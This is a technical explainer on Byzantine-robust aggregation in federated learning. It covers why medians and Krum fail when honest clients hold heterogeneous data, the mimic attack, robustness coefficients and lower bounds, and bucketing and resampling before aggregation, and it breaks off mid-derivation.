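# Bucketing, resampling and nearest-neighbor mixing before robust aggregation

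## Why do robust aggregation rules fail when honest clients hold different data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns only that update. The update is usually a gradient, a vector that describes how the model's error changes with each parameter. The server combines the updates into one, adjusts the model and begins the next round.

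If client updates are combined by averaging, a single bad client can make the result any vector it chooses. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the other clients' updates sum to S, a client that sends nU − S makes the average of all n updates equal U. A client that may send any vector, whether through malice or broken hardware, is called Byzantine. It may also collude with others and know the honest updates. Below, n is the number of clients, f the number of Byzantine ones (always fewer than half) and δ = f/n the attacker share.

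To tolerate Byzantine clients, the server can replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, a function meant to stay near the honest average whatever those clients send. Many such rules have proofs, but the early proofs assume conditions that federated learning rarely meets. Blanchard and colleagues, for instance, assume that all honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. Honest updates then form a cluster, and any update far from it is suspect.

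### Two reasons why honest clients disagree

Honest updates can differ because of sampling noise. A client usually computes its gradient on a random batch rather than on all its data, and another batch would have given a slightly different gradient. Papers usually write σ² for the upper bound on the variance of this noise within one client.

They can also differ because the clients' data differ. Hospitals specialise in different diseases, and people of different ages photograph different things. Write $\nabla L_i$ for the gradient that client i would get from its whole dataset, and $\nabla L$ for the mean of these over the honest clients. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure heterogeneity by a bound G² on the average squared distance from that mean:

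$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla L_i-\nabla L\|^2\le G^2.$$

Some papers write ζ² for the same quantity. No batch appears in the formula, so G² can be large even when σ² is zero.

Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, show where G² comes from when clients hold different mixes of classes. With enough data, a client's gradient is approximately

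$$\nabla L_i\approx\sum_c p_i^c\,\mu^c,$$

where $p_i^c$ is the share of class c in the client's data and $\mu^c$ is the average gradient over all examples of class c. Two clients with different shares therefore send different gradients, provided the class gradients themselves differ. They can differ a lot. Erbani and colleagues trained a small network to tell three species of iris apart and found that the class gradients often stood at more than a right angle to one another. For two of the species they were at times nearly opposite.

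### The standard rules

Five rules recur in this literature. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the updates the server receives.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f.
- The geometric median is the vector v that minimises $\sum_i\|v-x_i\|$, the total distance to all updates. Some papers call it RFA, for robust federated averaging.
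- Krum gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest fellow updates, and returns the update with the lowest score.
- Centered clipping starts from a guess v of the average and moves it by the mean of the differences $x_i-v$, after shortening any difference longer than a chosen radius τ:

$$v+\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call Krum and the two medians "middle-seekers". Each is designed to find a point where the updates are concentrated, on the assumption that the honest average is there too.

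### Nine clients

For example, suppose nine clients train a one-parameter model, so each update is a single number. Four honest clients send −1 and four honest clients send +1. The ninth is an attacker that copies the +1. The mean of the honest updates is 0.

The server receives five copies of +1 and four of −1. The median is the fifth value in order, which is +1, and the geometric median of single numbers is the same. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 = 6 nearest neighbors. For an update at +1, four of those neighbors are also at +1 and two are at −1, each at a squared distance of 4, so the score is 8. For an update at −1, three neighbors are at −1 and three are at +1, so the score is 12. Krum returns +1 because it has the lower score.

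The plain average would have been 1/9, or about 0.11. The trimmed mean, which drops one value at each end, gives 1/7, or about 0.14. The result of centered clipping depends on its radius τ. Starting from 0, it returns the plain average if τ is large enough that nothing is clipped. With a small τ and many repetitions, it moves toward the median, settling at 0.6 when τ = 0.5.

So one attacker in nine, sending a value that four honest clients also sent, moves three of the best-known rules as far from the honest mean as any honest client lies. It does much less to the average that those rules were meant to improve on. (The average is still no answer, since the same attacker could have sent a million.)

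The example describes the point where training should stop. At the best model for the honest clients as a whole, their gradients cancel even though they are not all zero. Suppose client i has the loss $(x-a_i)^2/2$, with $a_i=-1$ for the clients that send +1 at x = 0 and $a_i=+1$ for the others. The best compromise is x = 0. But the median there is +1, so the server moves the model away and, as long as the attacker keeps copying, keeps moving it until it reaches x = −1. This is the model that the four copied clients would have trained alone, and it doubles the average honest loss from 0.5 to 1.

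An attacker can also exploit Krum without copying. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that Krum may alternate between honest subgroups or select an attack placed between them as if it were the consensus. Suppose the model in the nine-client example has a second parameter, for which every honest client sends 0, and the attacker sends (0, 0.7). The attacker's six nearest neighbours are each at a squared distance of 1.49, so its score is 8.94, while every honest client scores 9.49. Krum therefore returns the attacker's vector, which has an error on the second parameter, where all honest clients agreed.

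### Failure with no attacker at all

The attacker in the example only breaks a tie. With an odd number of honest clients at ±1 and no malicious ones, the median and Krum still have to return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. The failure doesn't require two equal groups either. Karimireddy and colleagues give a skewed distribution, with density $3x^{-4}$ for x ≥ 1, whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26, and more samples do not close the gap. This was acceptable in classical robust statistics, where the main goal was to keep outliers from moving an estimate arbitrarily far, but training needs an estimate close to the mean in every round.

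Karimireddy, He and Jaggi tested the problem on real data in a second paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (first posted in 2020, published in 2022). They thinned MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that each digit had about half as many images as the one before, which made the most common digit some 500 times as frequent as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and divided them equally, in order, among the clients (20 in the main text, 24 in the appendix). Roughly half the clients therefore held only the most common digit, a quarter held the next, and a handful shared the rest.

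In experiments with no attackers, every robust rule came within about one percentage point of the plain average's accuracy when the clients held randomly mixed data. When each client held a different part of the data, accuracy fell from 97.72% to 80.36% for the coordinate-wise median and from 98.62% to 82.60% for the geometric median.

Those figures overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers thinned the test images in the same way. The two most common digits make up about 75% of the test set, and the three most common about 87%, so a model with 80% accuracy could have learned two digits well and part of a third. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the result as showing that models trained with these rules learned the top two or three classes and ignored the rest. Clients with rare digits look like outliers to the server, so rules designed to discount outliers consistently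 discount them.

### The mimic attack

Since imbalance alone does this much damage, an attacker can do harm by creating it. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in the same paper, all Byzantine clients send copies of one honest client's update. To choose that client, they observe the honest updates for about one pass over the data, estimate the direction in which these vary most, and pick a client whose updates lie far out along that direction.

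The test used 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and the full, balanced MNIST. The 20 honest clients again held sorted slices, so each digit belonged to about two of them. When the five attackers copied one honest client, about seven of the 25 updates came from a single digit and about two from each of the others. Krum was especially vulnerable because five of the 18 distances in the copied client's score were zero. Its accuracy fell from 90.36% on mixed data to 37.33% on sorted data.

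The table gives the full results of both experiments. The first ran for 4,500 steps and the second for only 600, which is probably why even the plain average scores lower in the last two columns.

| Rule | No attacker, mixed data (%) | No attacker, imbalanced and split by digit (%) | Mimic attack, mixed data (%) | Mimic attack, split by digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
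| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 |

Filtering cannot stop this attack because a filter can use only the vectors, and the attackers send copies of vectors that honest clients sent. Any test strict enough to reject the copies also rejects the original, which discards an honest client's data. Attackers can evade a check for exact duplicates by adding a little noise to each copy. Attackers don't have to send copies, either. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes the general problem as a similarity gap: the further apart honest gradients are, the more room there is for a harmful update that looks like one of them. This ambiguity also puts a lower bound on the error of every possible rule.

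The attack has almost no effect on mixed data (third column). The honest clients all send roughly the same gradient, so overweighting one of them is harmless.

### Why larger batches do not help

When all clients draw on the same data, their gradients differ only because of noise, and averaging a gradient over a batch of b examples divides its variance by b. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires the noise to be small relative to the gradient, and they rely on this averaging to meet that condition. Karimireddy and colleagues, in their paper on history, saw the medians and Krum fail on imbalanced digits drawn from a common pool, but they note that these rules may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches.

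With different data the cure stops working. Take two honest clients i and j with independent batches of size b, and let σ² be the noise variance of a single example. The expected squared distance between their updates is at most

$$\|\nabla L_i-\nabla L_j\|^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{b}.$$

A larger batch shrinks the second term but not the first. Erbani and colleagues prove that as the total amount of data goes to infinity, each client's gradient converges to the average for its own mix of classes, and these averages stay different. For example, a client that holds only sevens will still have a different gradient from one that holds only threes, even if both gradients are computed exactly.

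Momentum has the same limit. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out noise over many rounds. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that momentum removes the part of the final error that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from heterogeneity.

### Centered clipping, and results since 2022

Centered clipping seems to be the exception in the table, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommended it for practical use, but neither experiment tests it very hard. The researchers set the radius at 10 when clients send plain gradients, and if a radius is large enough that little gets clipped, the rule is nearly the same as averaging. Plain averaging does just as well as centered clipping in all four columns, because no attacker in either experiment sends anything large.

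*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that centered clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a classical compromise between the mean and the median. It also proves that outliers bias the result whenever honest clients differ and the outliers' pulls do not cancel. The bias grows with both heterogeneity and the attacker share. It appears even if the rule starts from the exact honest mean, because a clipped outlier still pulls with a force of τ, the clipping radius. If the attacker in the nine-client example sends a huge positive number, the paper's formula and radius give a result of about 0.38 instead of 0, which is far better than +1 but still biased. In the paper's experiments, the rule broke down under large outliers when heterogeneity was strong or there were many attackers.

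The other robust rules also lose accuracy when honest clients hold different data. Erbani and colleagues ran 17 clients at three levels of class imbalance and averaged accuracy over four robust rules (both medians, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum), five attacks and the whole course of training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with four attackers, accuracy was 60.4% at the mildest imbalance, 48.1% at the middle level and 36.7% at the strongest. On MNIST with two attackers, it fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%. Heterogeneity reduces accuracy most when the task is hard or the group of attackers is sizeable.

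### Averaging before aggregating

The medians and Krum fail because they are designed to return a representative update, and there may be none when clients hold different data. The remedies leave the rule unchanged, but the server first averages updates in groups and then applies the rule to the group averages. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for research on robust federated learning, calls such a step pre-aggregation. Bucketing forms the groups at random. Nearest-neighbor mixing replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. In the nine-client example, a −1 and a +1 that land in the same group average to 0, which is the honest mean and a value that no client sent. Averaging thus gives the rule more representative values to work with, even when no single client's update represents the others.

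## How close to the honest average can any aggregation rule get?

In the nine-client example, the median missed the honest mean by 1, which is a large error only because the honest updates were at ±1. If they had been at ±0.001, the median would have missed by 0.001, and the error would have barely affected training. A useful definition of robustness therefore compares a rule's error with the spread of the honest updates.

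### Two definitions

Allouah and colleagues call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for every list of n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the vectors in S. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of S. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of n − f clients that might be the honest one. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. The plain average has no finite κ once f is at least 1, because a single attacker can drag it any distance. In the nine-client example, the honest variance is 1 and the median's squared error is 1, so the median's κ for n = 9 and f = 1 cannot be below 1.

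Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proposed a definition that allows for randomness, both in the updates and in the rule. Suppose that at least (1 − δ)n of the inputs are honest, and that any two honest inputs have an expected squared distance of at most ρ². A rule is an agnostic robust aggregator if, for every δ up to some maximum below one half,

$$\mathbb E\,\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x\|^2\;\le\;c\,\delta\rho^2,$$

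where $\bar x$ is the honest average and c is a constant. "Agnostic" means that the rule works without knowing ρ, which changes as training goes on. (It may know δ.) Centered clipping does not qualify, since the right clipping radius depends on ρ. When δ = 0 the bound is zero, so a qualifying rule must return the exact average if there are no attackers. The medians and Krum already fail that requirement on their own.

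To get from κ to c, note that the variance of a set is half the average squared distance between its members. An (f, κ)-robust rule therefore has a squared error of at most κ/2 times the average squared distance between honest inputs. Taking expectations turns this into κρ²/2, which equals cδρ² when

$$c=\frac{\kappa}{2\delta}=\frac{\kappa n}{2f}.$$

So c stays constant only if κ shrinks in proportion to the attacker share. For a rule whose κ stays at 4, c is 20 with 10% attackers and 200 with 1%.

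Allouah and colleagues prove the conversion in this direction only, and the reverse fails in general. (f, κ)-robustness holds for every input, including the worst one an attacker can find, whereas the agnostic definition limits only the average squared error. A randomised rule that returns the exact honest mean in 99 rounds out of 100 and misses by a squared distance of 100cδρ² in the other satisfies the agnostic definition, because its average squared error is cδρ². Even for a rule with no randomness, the reverse conversion gives a weaker bound, because ρ² has to cover the most distant honest pair. If one honest client is far from all the rest, that pair's squared distance is about n − f times the honest variance.

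### A limit for every rule

How small can κ be? Allouah and colleagues answer with a very simple input: n − f zeros and f ones.

The honest group might be the n − f zeros. Their variance is 0, so an (f, κ)-robust rule has to return exactly 0, whatever its κ. But the honest group might also consist of all f ones and n − 2f of the zeros, in which case the attackers are among the clients that sent zero. This group has mean f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule has seen the same numbers and still returns 0, so

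$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2}{\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}}=\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

The same input shows why attackers must be a minority. If n ≤ 2f, some group of n − f clients sent only ones, and the rule would have to return 1 as well as 0.

With 100 clients the limit is about 0.01 for one attacker, 0.125 for ten and 2 for forty.

The attackers in this proof need not send anything odd. The rule discards the ones because it has to be ready for the case in which the ones are hostile, and this readiness has a cost even when everybody is honest. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) works out the cost. If a rule can withstand $\hat f$ attackers and only f are present, its coefficient for the actual situation is still at least

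$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

For example, a server with 20 honest clients that prepares for five attackers has a coefficient of at least 5/15, or about 0.33. Preparing for only one attacker would lower this minimum to 1/19. Ruan and colleagues also treat this bias as an unavoidable consequence of protecting against attackers.

### A limit for every training algorithm

The zeros-and-ones argument covers one round of aggregation. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the server keeps records of each client over thousands of rounds or uses something other than an aggregation rule. They describe two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart.

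In one world no client is malicious, but a share δ of them hold unusual data. The model has one parameter x. Ordinary clients have the loss $\mu x^2/2$, for some μ > 0, and unusual clients have the loss $\mu x^2/2-(\zeta/\sqrt\delta)\,x$. The average gradient is $\mu x-\zeta\sqrt\delta$, so the best model is $x=\zeta\sqrt\delta/\mu$. The heterogeneity is ζ²(1 − δ), within the permitted ζ².

In the other world, the unusual clients are attackers. They have no such data but send exactly the gradients they would send if they did. The honest clients all have the loss $\mu x^2/2$, so their heterogeneity is zero and the best model is $x = 0$.

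The server receives the same messages in both worlds, in every round, so it ends with the same model $\hat x$. The true honest gradient there is $\mu\hat x-\zeta\sqrt\delta$ in the world of rare data and $\mu\hat x$ in the world of attackers. These two numbers differ by $\zeta\sqrt\delta$, so at least one of them has a size of $\zeta\sqrt\delta/2$ or more. In that world,

$$\|\nabla L(\hat x)\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}.$$

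If the algorithm makes random choices, the same argument applies to the expected squared gradient.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of rounds, the batch size or the computing power available. Records of past behaviour don't help either, since an attacker can imitate a rare client from start to finish. The limit also falls more slowly than the share of attackers. With 20% attackers, the gradient can have a length of 0.22ζ, and with 1% it can still have a length of 0.05ζ.

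Allouah and colleagues prove a variant with exactly f attackers in both worlds. Here f clients send the unusual gradients throughout. Either they are the attackers, or they are honest and f of the ordinary-looking clients are the attackers, just as with the zeros and ones. The limit becomes

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2,$$

which is close to the other bound when attackers are few but grows without limit as they approach half of the clients.

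The limit depends on the assumption about heterogeneity. The rare-data scenario requires honest clients that still disagree at the best model. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a sufficiently large model may fit every client's data at once, so that each honest gradient vanishes at the optimum. They replace the constant ζ² with $B^2\|\nabla L\|^2$, which shrinks as training converges, and prove that an agnostic robust aggregator can then reach the exact optimum, provided that B² < 1/(60cδ). Whether a given federation meets these conditions is an empirical question, and the limit still applies where honest clients' best models differ.

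### From κ to training error

So far κ describes a single round. Allouah and colleagues connect it to the trained model with a short argument about gradient descent. Let K be the smoothness constant of the average honest loss, meaning that its gradient changes by at most K times the distance the model moves. (Papers write L for this, which here already stands for the loss.) In each round the server aggregates the full gradients into a vector R and moves the model from θ to θ − R/K. Smoothness then gives

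$$L(\theta_{\text{new}})\;\le\;L(\theta)-\frac{1}{2K}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2+\frac{1}{2K}\|R-\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

The middle term is the progress that exact gradient descent would guarantee. The last term is the damage done by the aggregation error. The honest gradients have a variance of at most G², so (f, κ)-robustness limits that squared error to κG². Now add up the inequality over T rounds. The losses cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last, and the average squared gradient over the run is at most

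$$\kappa G^2+\frac{2K\Delta}{T},$$

where Δ is the initial gap, the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible one.

The bound that Allouah and colleagues publish is looser, at

$$4\kappa G^2+\frac{4K\Delta}{T},$$

and they state it for the model at which the aggregate R was shortest. It certainly holds for the average round and for the best one. For the model they name, the last step of their proof puts R in the place of the true gradient, and keeping the two apart raises the constants to 10 and 8. These constants matter little here. In every version more training drives the second term to zero and leaves the first where it was.

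In the nine-client example, the median leaves the model at x = −1, where the squared honest gradient is 1. G² is also 1, so the error equals the first term, κG², with κ = 1.

For random batches with suitable momentum, Allouah and colleagues bound the expected squared gradient by 36κG² plus terms that vanish over time. A better proof could not remove the dependence on κ. Ruan and colleagues show that for any κ there are a training problem and an (f, κ)-robust rule that together leave an error of order κG². They construct a rule that errs as far as its κ permits in every round, so that the errors add up to a steady drift toward the wrong model. (Real rules may err less consistently, so this says how bad a rule with a given κ can be, not how bad each one is.)

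By the two-worlds limit, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order (f/n)G². Gradient descent with a robust rule reaches order κG², so a rule whose κ is of order f/n is optimal up to a constant factor. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) bases its guarantees for compressed updates on the same definition of κ.

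### What the standard rules achieve

Allouah and colleagues prove the following coefficients, with r = f/(n − 2f). The last three columns evaluate them for 100 clients.

| Rule | Proved κ | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.06 | 6.75 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
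| Limit for any rule | r | 0.01 | 0.125 | 2 |

The figures for the four rules are upper bounds, so the true coefficients may be smaller. The table uses a variant of Krum that counts one more neighbor than the original.

The proof for the geometric median uses little more than the triangle inequality. Let v be the geometric median and D its distance from the honest mean. Compare the total distance from v to all updates with the total distance from the honest mean. Moving from the honest mean to v shortens the distance to each of the f attackers by at most D. For each honest update i, it adds at least D minus twice that update's own distance from the honest mean. The total from v cannot be the larger one, because v minimises it, and so

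$$(n-2f)\,D\;\le\;2\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|.$$

Dividing by n − 2f and squaring gives the coefficient in the table. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) follows the same steps but stops before squaring, which gives 2(1 + r) for a version of the definition that uses unsquared distances. The squared result also holds for the coordinate-wise median, because the two medians are the same for single numbers and squared errors add up over coordinates. Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for this rule combined with bucketing, but that bound grows with the number of model parameters.

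Unlike the other rules' coefficients, the trimmed mean's goes to zero as f does. In each coordinate, the values it keeps differ from the honest values in at most 3f places, because up to f attackers can survive the trimming and up to 2f honest clients can be trimmed. A surviving attacker must also lie between honest values that the rule trimmed, so it is no further from the honest mean than one of those. The error thus comes from at most 3f terms, comparable in size to honest deviations, in an average over n − 2f values, which is why the coefficient has a factor of f. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives the same formula.

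With 40 attackers in 100 (last column), the trimmed mean loses this advantage. Its proved coefficient is no better than the medians' and is 18 times the limit. The trimmed mean matches the limit in order of magnitude only when the attacker share is clearly below one half.

### Why fewer attackers do not help the medians or Krum

The true coefficients of the rules with a 4 or a 6 in the table do not go to zero, so no tighter proof could bring those constants to zero. Allouah and colleagues show this by generalising the nine-client example to any n and f. Split the n − f honest clients as evenly as possible between −1 and +1, giving +1 the extra client if their number is odd, and let all f attackers send +1. Then +1 has a strict majority, and both medians and Krum return it.

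If n − f is even, the honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so κ is at least 1. If n − f is odd, the honest mean moves slightly toward +1, to 1/(n − f), and

$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{\left(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\right)^2}{1-\frac{1}{(n-f)^2}}=\frac{n-f-1}{n-f+1}.$$

This value approaches 1 as the number of clients grows, and it is always at least one half because an odd n − f is at least 3 here.

No term in this argument shrinks as attackers become rarer, so even with a million honest clients and one attacker, these rules can miss the honest mean by one standard deviation. On the same input, the trimmed mean returns about 0.000001.

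The medians and Krum have a κ of constant order, while the limit is of order f/n, so their guaranteed training error does not improve as f/n falls. Pre-aggregation is meant to close this gap by averaging updates before applying the rule. It can bring κ down to order f/n, although the constant factor remains well above the limit's. The trimmed mean has a κ of order f/n without mixing. On this worst-case measure alone, a server that can use the trimmed mean has little reason to mix updates first, and any case for doing so has to come from smaller constants or experiments.

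### A sharper coefficient, and MultiKrum

Under the definition of Allouah and colleagues, a rule that is (f, 5)-robust is also (f, 6)-robust, so a rule does not have a single κ. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define κ* as the supremum, over all inputs and all possible honest groups, of the squared error divided by the honest variance. This is the smallest κ for which the rule is robust. Any proved κ is an upper bound on κ*, and the ratio for any one input and honest group is a lower bound.

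For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues lower the constant from 6 to (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83. They also find an input that is worse than the ±1 example when there are many attackers, which gives κ* ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n and (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, Krum's κ* is therefore still only known to be between 1.20 and 6.56. They leave the exact coefficients of the medians and the trimmed mean open.

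Their main subject is MultiKrum, which ranks updates by Krum's score but returns the average of the m best instead of the single best. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that it is robust. The most favourable choice in their analysis is m = n − f, for which they prove

$$\kappa^*\;\le\;\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2.$$

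With 100 clients and 10 attackers, MultiKrum's value is 2.62, much better than Krum's 6.56. But MultiKrum's value tends to 1 as attackers become rare, which would put it in the same class as the medians.

That appears to be a weakness of the proof rather than of the rule. The published argument bounds the honest updates in MultiKrum's selection as if their deviations from the honest mean could all point the same way. In fact the deviations of the whole honest group sum to zero, and the proof for the trimmed mean makes use of this. The same step works here. MultiKrum's selection and the honest group both have n − f members, and they differ by at most f attackers let in and equally many honest clients left out. Only these contribute to the error. Two lemmas that Bareilles and colleagues prove along the way limit how far the admitted attackers can be from the honest mean, and together these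 facts give

$$\kappa^*\;\le\;\frac{2f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{\left(\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt f\right)^2}{n-2f}\right).$$

For few attackers this is about 6f/n, the same as the trimmed mean's coefficient. With 10 attackers in 100 it is 0.99.

MultiKrum cannot do much better than that. Bareilles and colleagues place f honest clients at −1, the other n − 2f honest clients at 0, and f attackers just below +1. If n > 3f, the clients at 0 get the best scores, and the attackers score slightly better than the honest clients at −1. MultiKrum therefore averages the clients at 0 with the attackers and returns almost f/(n − f), while the honest mean is −f/(n − f). So κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f), four times the lower bound for any rule.

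Krum and MultiKrum compute the same scores, so all of the improvement from constant order to order f/n comes from averaging many updates instead of returning one. MultiKrum averages after ranking the updates, while bucketing and nearest-neighbor mixing average before the aggregation rule is applied, so they can work with rules that don't rank updates.

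## How do bucketing and resampling work, and what do they guarantee?

Bucketing is a short step the server adds to every round, between receiving the updates and applying the robust rule. It has one setting, the bucket size s.

1. The server puts the n updates in random order.
2. It cuts the list into m = ⌈n/s⌉ buckets of s consecutive updates. If s does not divide n, the last bucket is smaller.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
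4. It applies the robust rule to the m averages, as if each came from a single client.

If π is the random order, the average of a full bucket i is

$$y_i=\frac1s\sum_{k=(i-1)s+1}^{is}x_{\pi(k)}.$$

With a bucket size of s = 1, the aggregation rule receives the original updates in a new order. With s = n, there is only one bucket, and the result is the plain average. Between these extremes, larger buckets bring the averages closer together, but each attacker corrupts the average of a whole bucket.

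### The nine clients in three buckets

In the nine-client example with the copying attacker, the median is +1 although the honest mean is 0. If the server forms three buckets of three, the five copies of +1 can fall into the buckets in three ways.

| Number of +1s in each bucket | Bucket averages | Median | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 1/3 | 64% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 | 21% |
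| 3, 2, 0 | 1, 1/3, −1 | 1/3 | 14% |

The median is +1/3 or −1/3 in every case, so the squared error falls from 1 to 1/9.

The errors also partly cancel over time, because the server reshuffles in each round and the sign of the error changes. The average output is about 0.19. If the server takes small steps and the attacker keeps copying, the model settles near x = −0.19, where the average honest loss is 0.518. The lowest possible loss is 0.5, and the median without buckets ended at a loss of 1.

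An attacker that sends a million does more damage than one that copies an honest value. Its bucket then has the largest average, so the median is the larger of the other two averages. In six shuffles out of seven, this is 1/3 or −1/3. In the seventh, a bucket without the attacker holds three +1s, and the median is +1, the same as without bucketing. Over all shuffles, the squared error averages about 0.24.

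### Resampling, the earlier form

Karimireddy and colleagues first published the method in 2020 under the name resampling. In that version, the server makes s copies of each of the n updates, shuffles the copies and places them in n groups of s. It then averages each group and passes the n averages to the robust rule. With nine clients and s = 3, the server places 27 copies in nine groups of three. A group may by chance contain the same update twice.

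Resampling makes exactly s copies of each update so that an attacker's update can appear in at most s of the n groups. This is the same worst-case share as in bucketing, where it appears in one of n/s groups. If the server instead filled each group by drawing afresh from all n updates, the attacker's update could appear in any number of groups.

Krum returns one of its inputs, which makes it easy to check how mixing changes whose updates are used. Karimireddy and colleagues counted Krum's selections in a run with 20 clients, a few of which had trained on deliberately wrong labels. Without mixing, Krum almost always chose an attacker's update. With s = 2 and s = 3, using copies as in resampling, its selections were spread more evenly over the clients.

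The researchers later replaced resampling with bucketing. They compared the two on handwritten digits split by class, with 24 clients, the geometric median as the robust rule and several attacks, and found that both converged at almost the same speed. Bucketing passes fewer vectors to the robust rule, which then needs less computation. Krum, for instance, compares every pair of its inputs. For 100 clients and s = 2, that means 4,950 pairs after resampling and 1,225 after bucketing.

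Bucketing also reduces variance slightly more than resampling, because no update can appear twice in a group. If all nine clients are honest and s = 3, a group average has 31% of the original variance under resampling and 25% under bucketing.

### Median-of-means and buffers

Allouah and colleagues note that bucketing resembles the median-of-means estimator, a much older statistical method. They cite three early sources for it: Nemirovsky and Yudin (1983) on optimisation; Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) on generating random combinatorial structures; and Alon, Matias and Szegedy (1996) on computing statistics with little memory.

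The median-of-means estimator is designed to make a large error in estimating a mean very unlikely, even if the data include occasional extreme values. It splits the sample into groups, averages each group and returns the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each average has at most a 25% chance of missing the true mean by more than two of its standard deviations. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the averages do, and that probability falls exponentially with the number of groups.

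When no attacker is involved and the sample points are independent draws from one distribution, any grouping works. In federated learning, clients have different data, and a fixed grouping could put similar clients together. Bucketing therefore has to randomize the grouping by shuffling.

A more closely related method comes from asynchronous learning, where the server updates the model without waiting for all clients. Gradients arrive one at a time, so the server can't compare a suspicious gradient with others. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, solve this by giving the server B buffers. The gradient from client k goes into buffer k mod B, so with 15 clients and five buffers, three clients share each buffer. Each buffer stores the average of the gradients it has received since the last model update. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the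 server applies a robust rule to the B averages, updates the model and empties the buffers.

The buffers give the server several candidates to compare. An attacker also can't gain influence by sending gradients more often than everyone else, because all its messages go into the same buffer and the model changes only when the other buffers have filled too. Clients never wait, because the server answers each gradient immediately with the latest model.

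Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as parallel work with a similar technique and a very different motivation. The main technical difference is that clients keep their buffers until a timer runs out, which happens when some buffer has stayed empty for too long. Until then, a buffer shared by similar clients produces a skewed average every time. In the nine-client example, fixed buckets would repeat an error of 1/3 in every round, and the model would settle 1/3 away from the optimum instead of 0.19. Reshuffling makes the expected average of every attacker-free bucket equal to the honest mean.

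### Why bucket averages lie closer together

The guarantee for bucketing depends on a lemma about clean buckets, which are buckets without a Byzantine client. If the expected squared distance between two different honest updates is ρ², then the expected squared distance between the averages of two clean buckets of s updates each is ρ²/s.

To see why, pair each member of the first bucket with a member of the second. If the pairs are $(a_1,b_1),\dots,(a_s,b_s)$, the difference between the two averages is

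$$y_i-y_j=\frac1s\sum_{k=1}^{s}\left(x_{a_k}-x_{b_k}\right).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives s squared distances and a number of cross terms such as

$$\langle x_{a_1}-x_{b_1},\;x_{a_2}-x_{b_2}\rangle.$$

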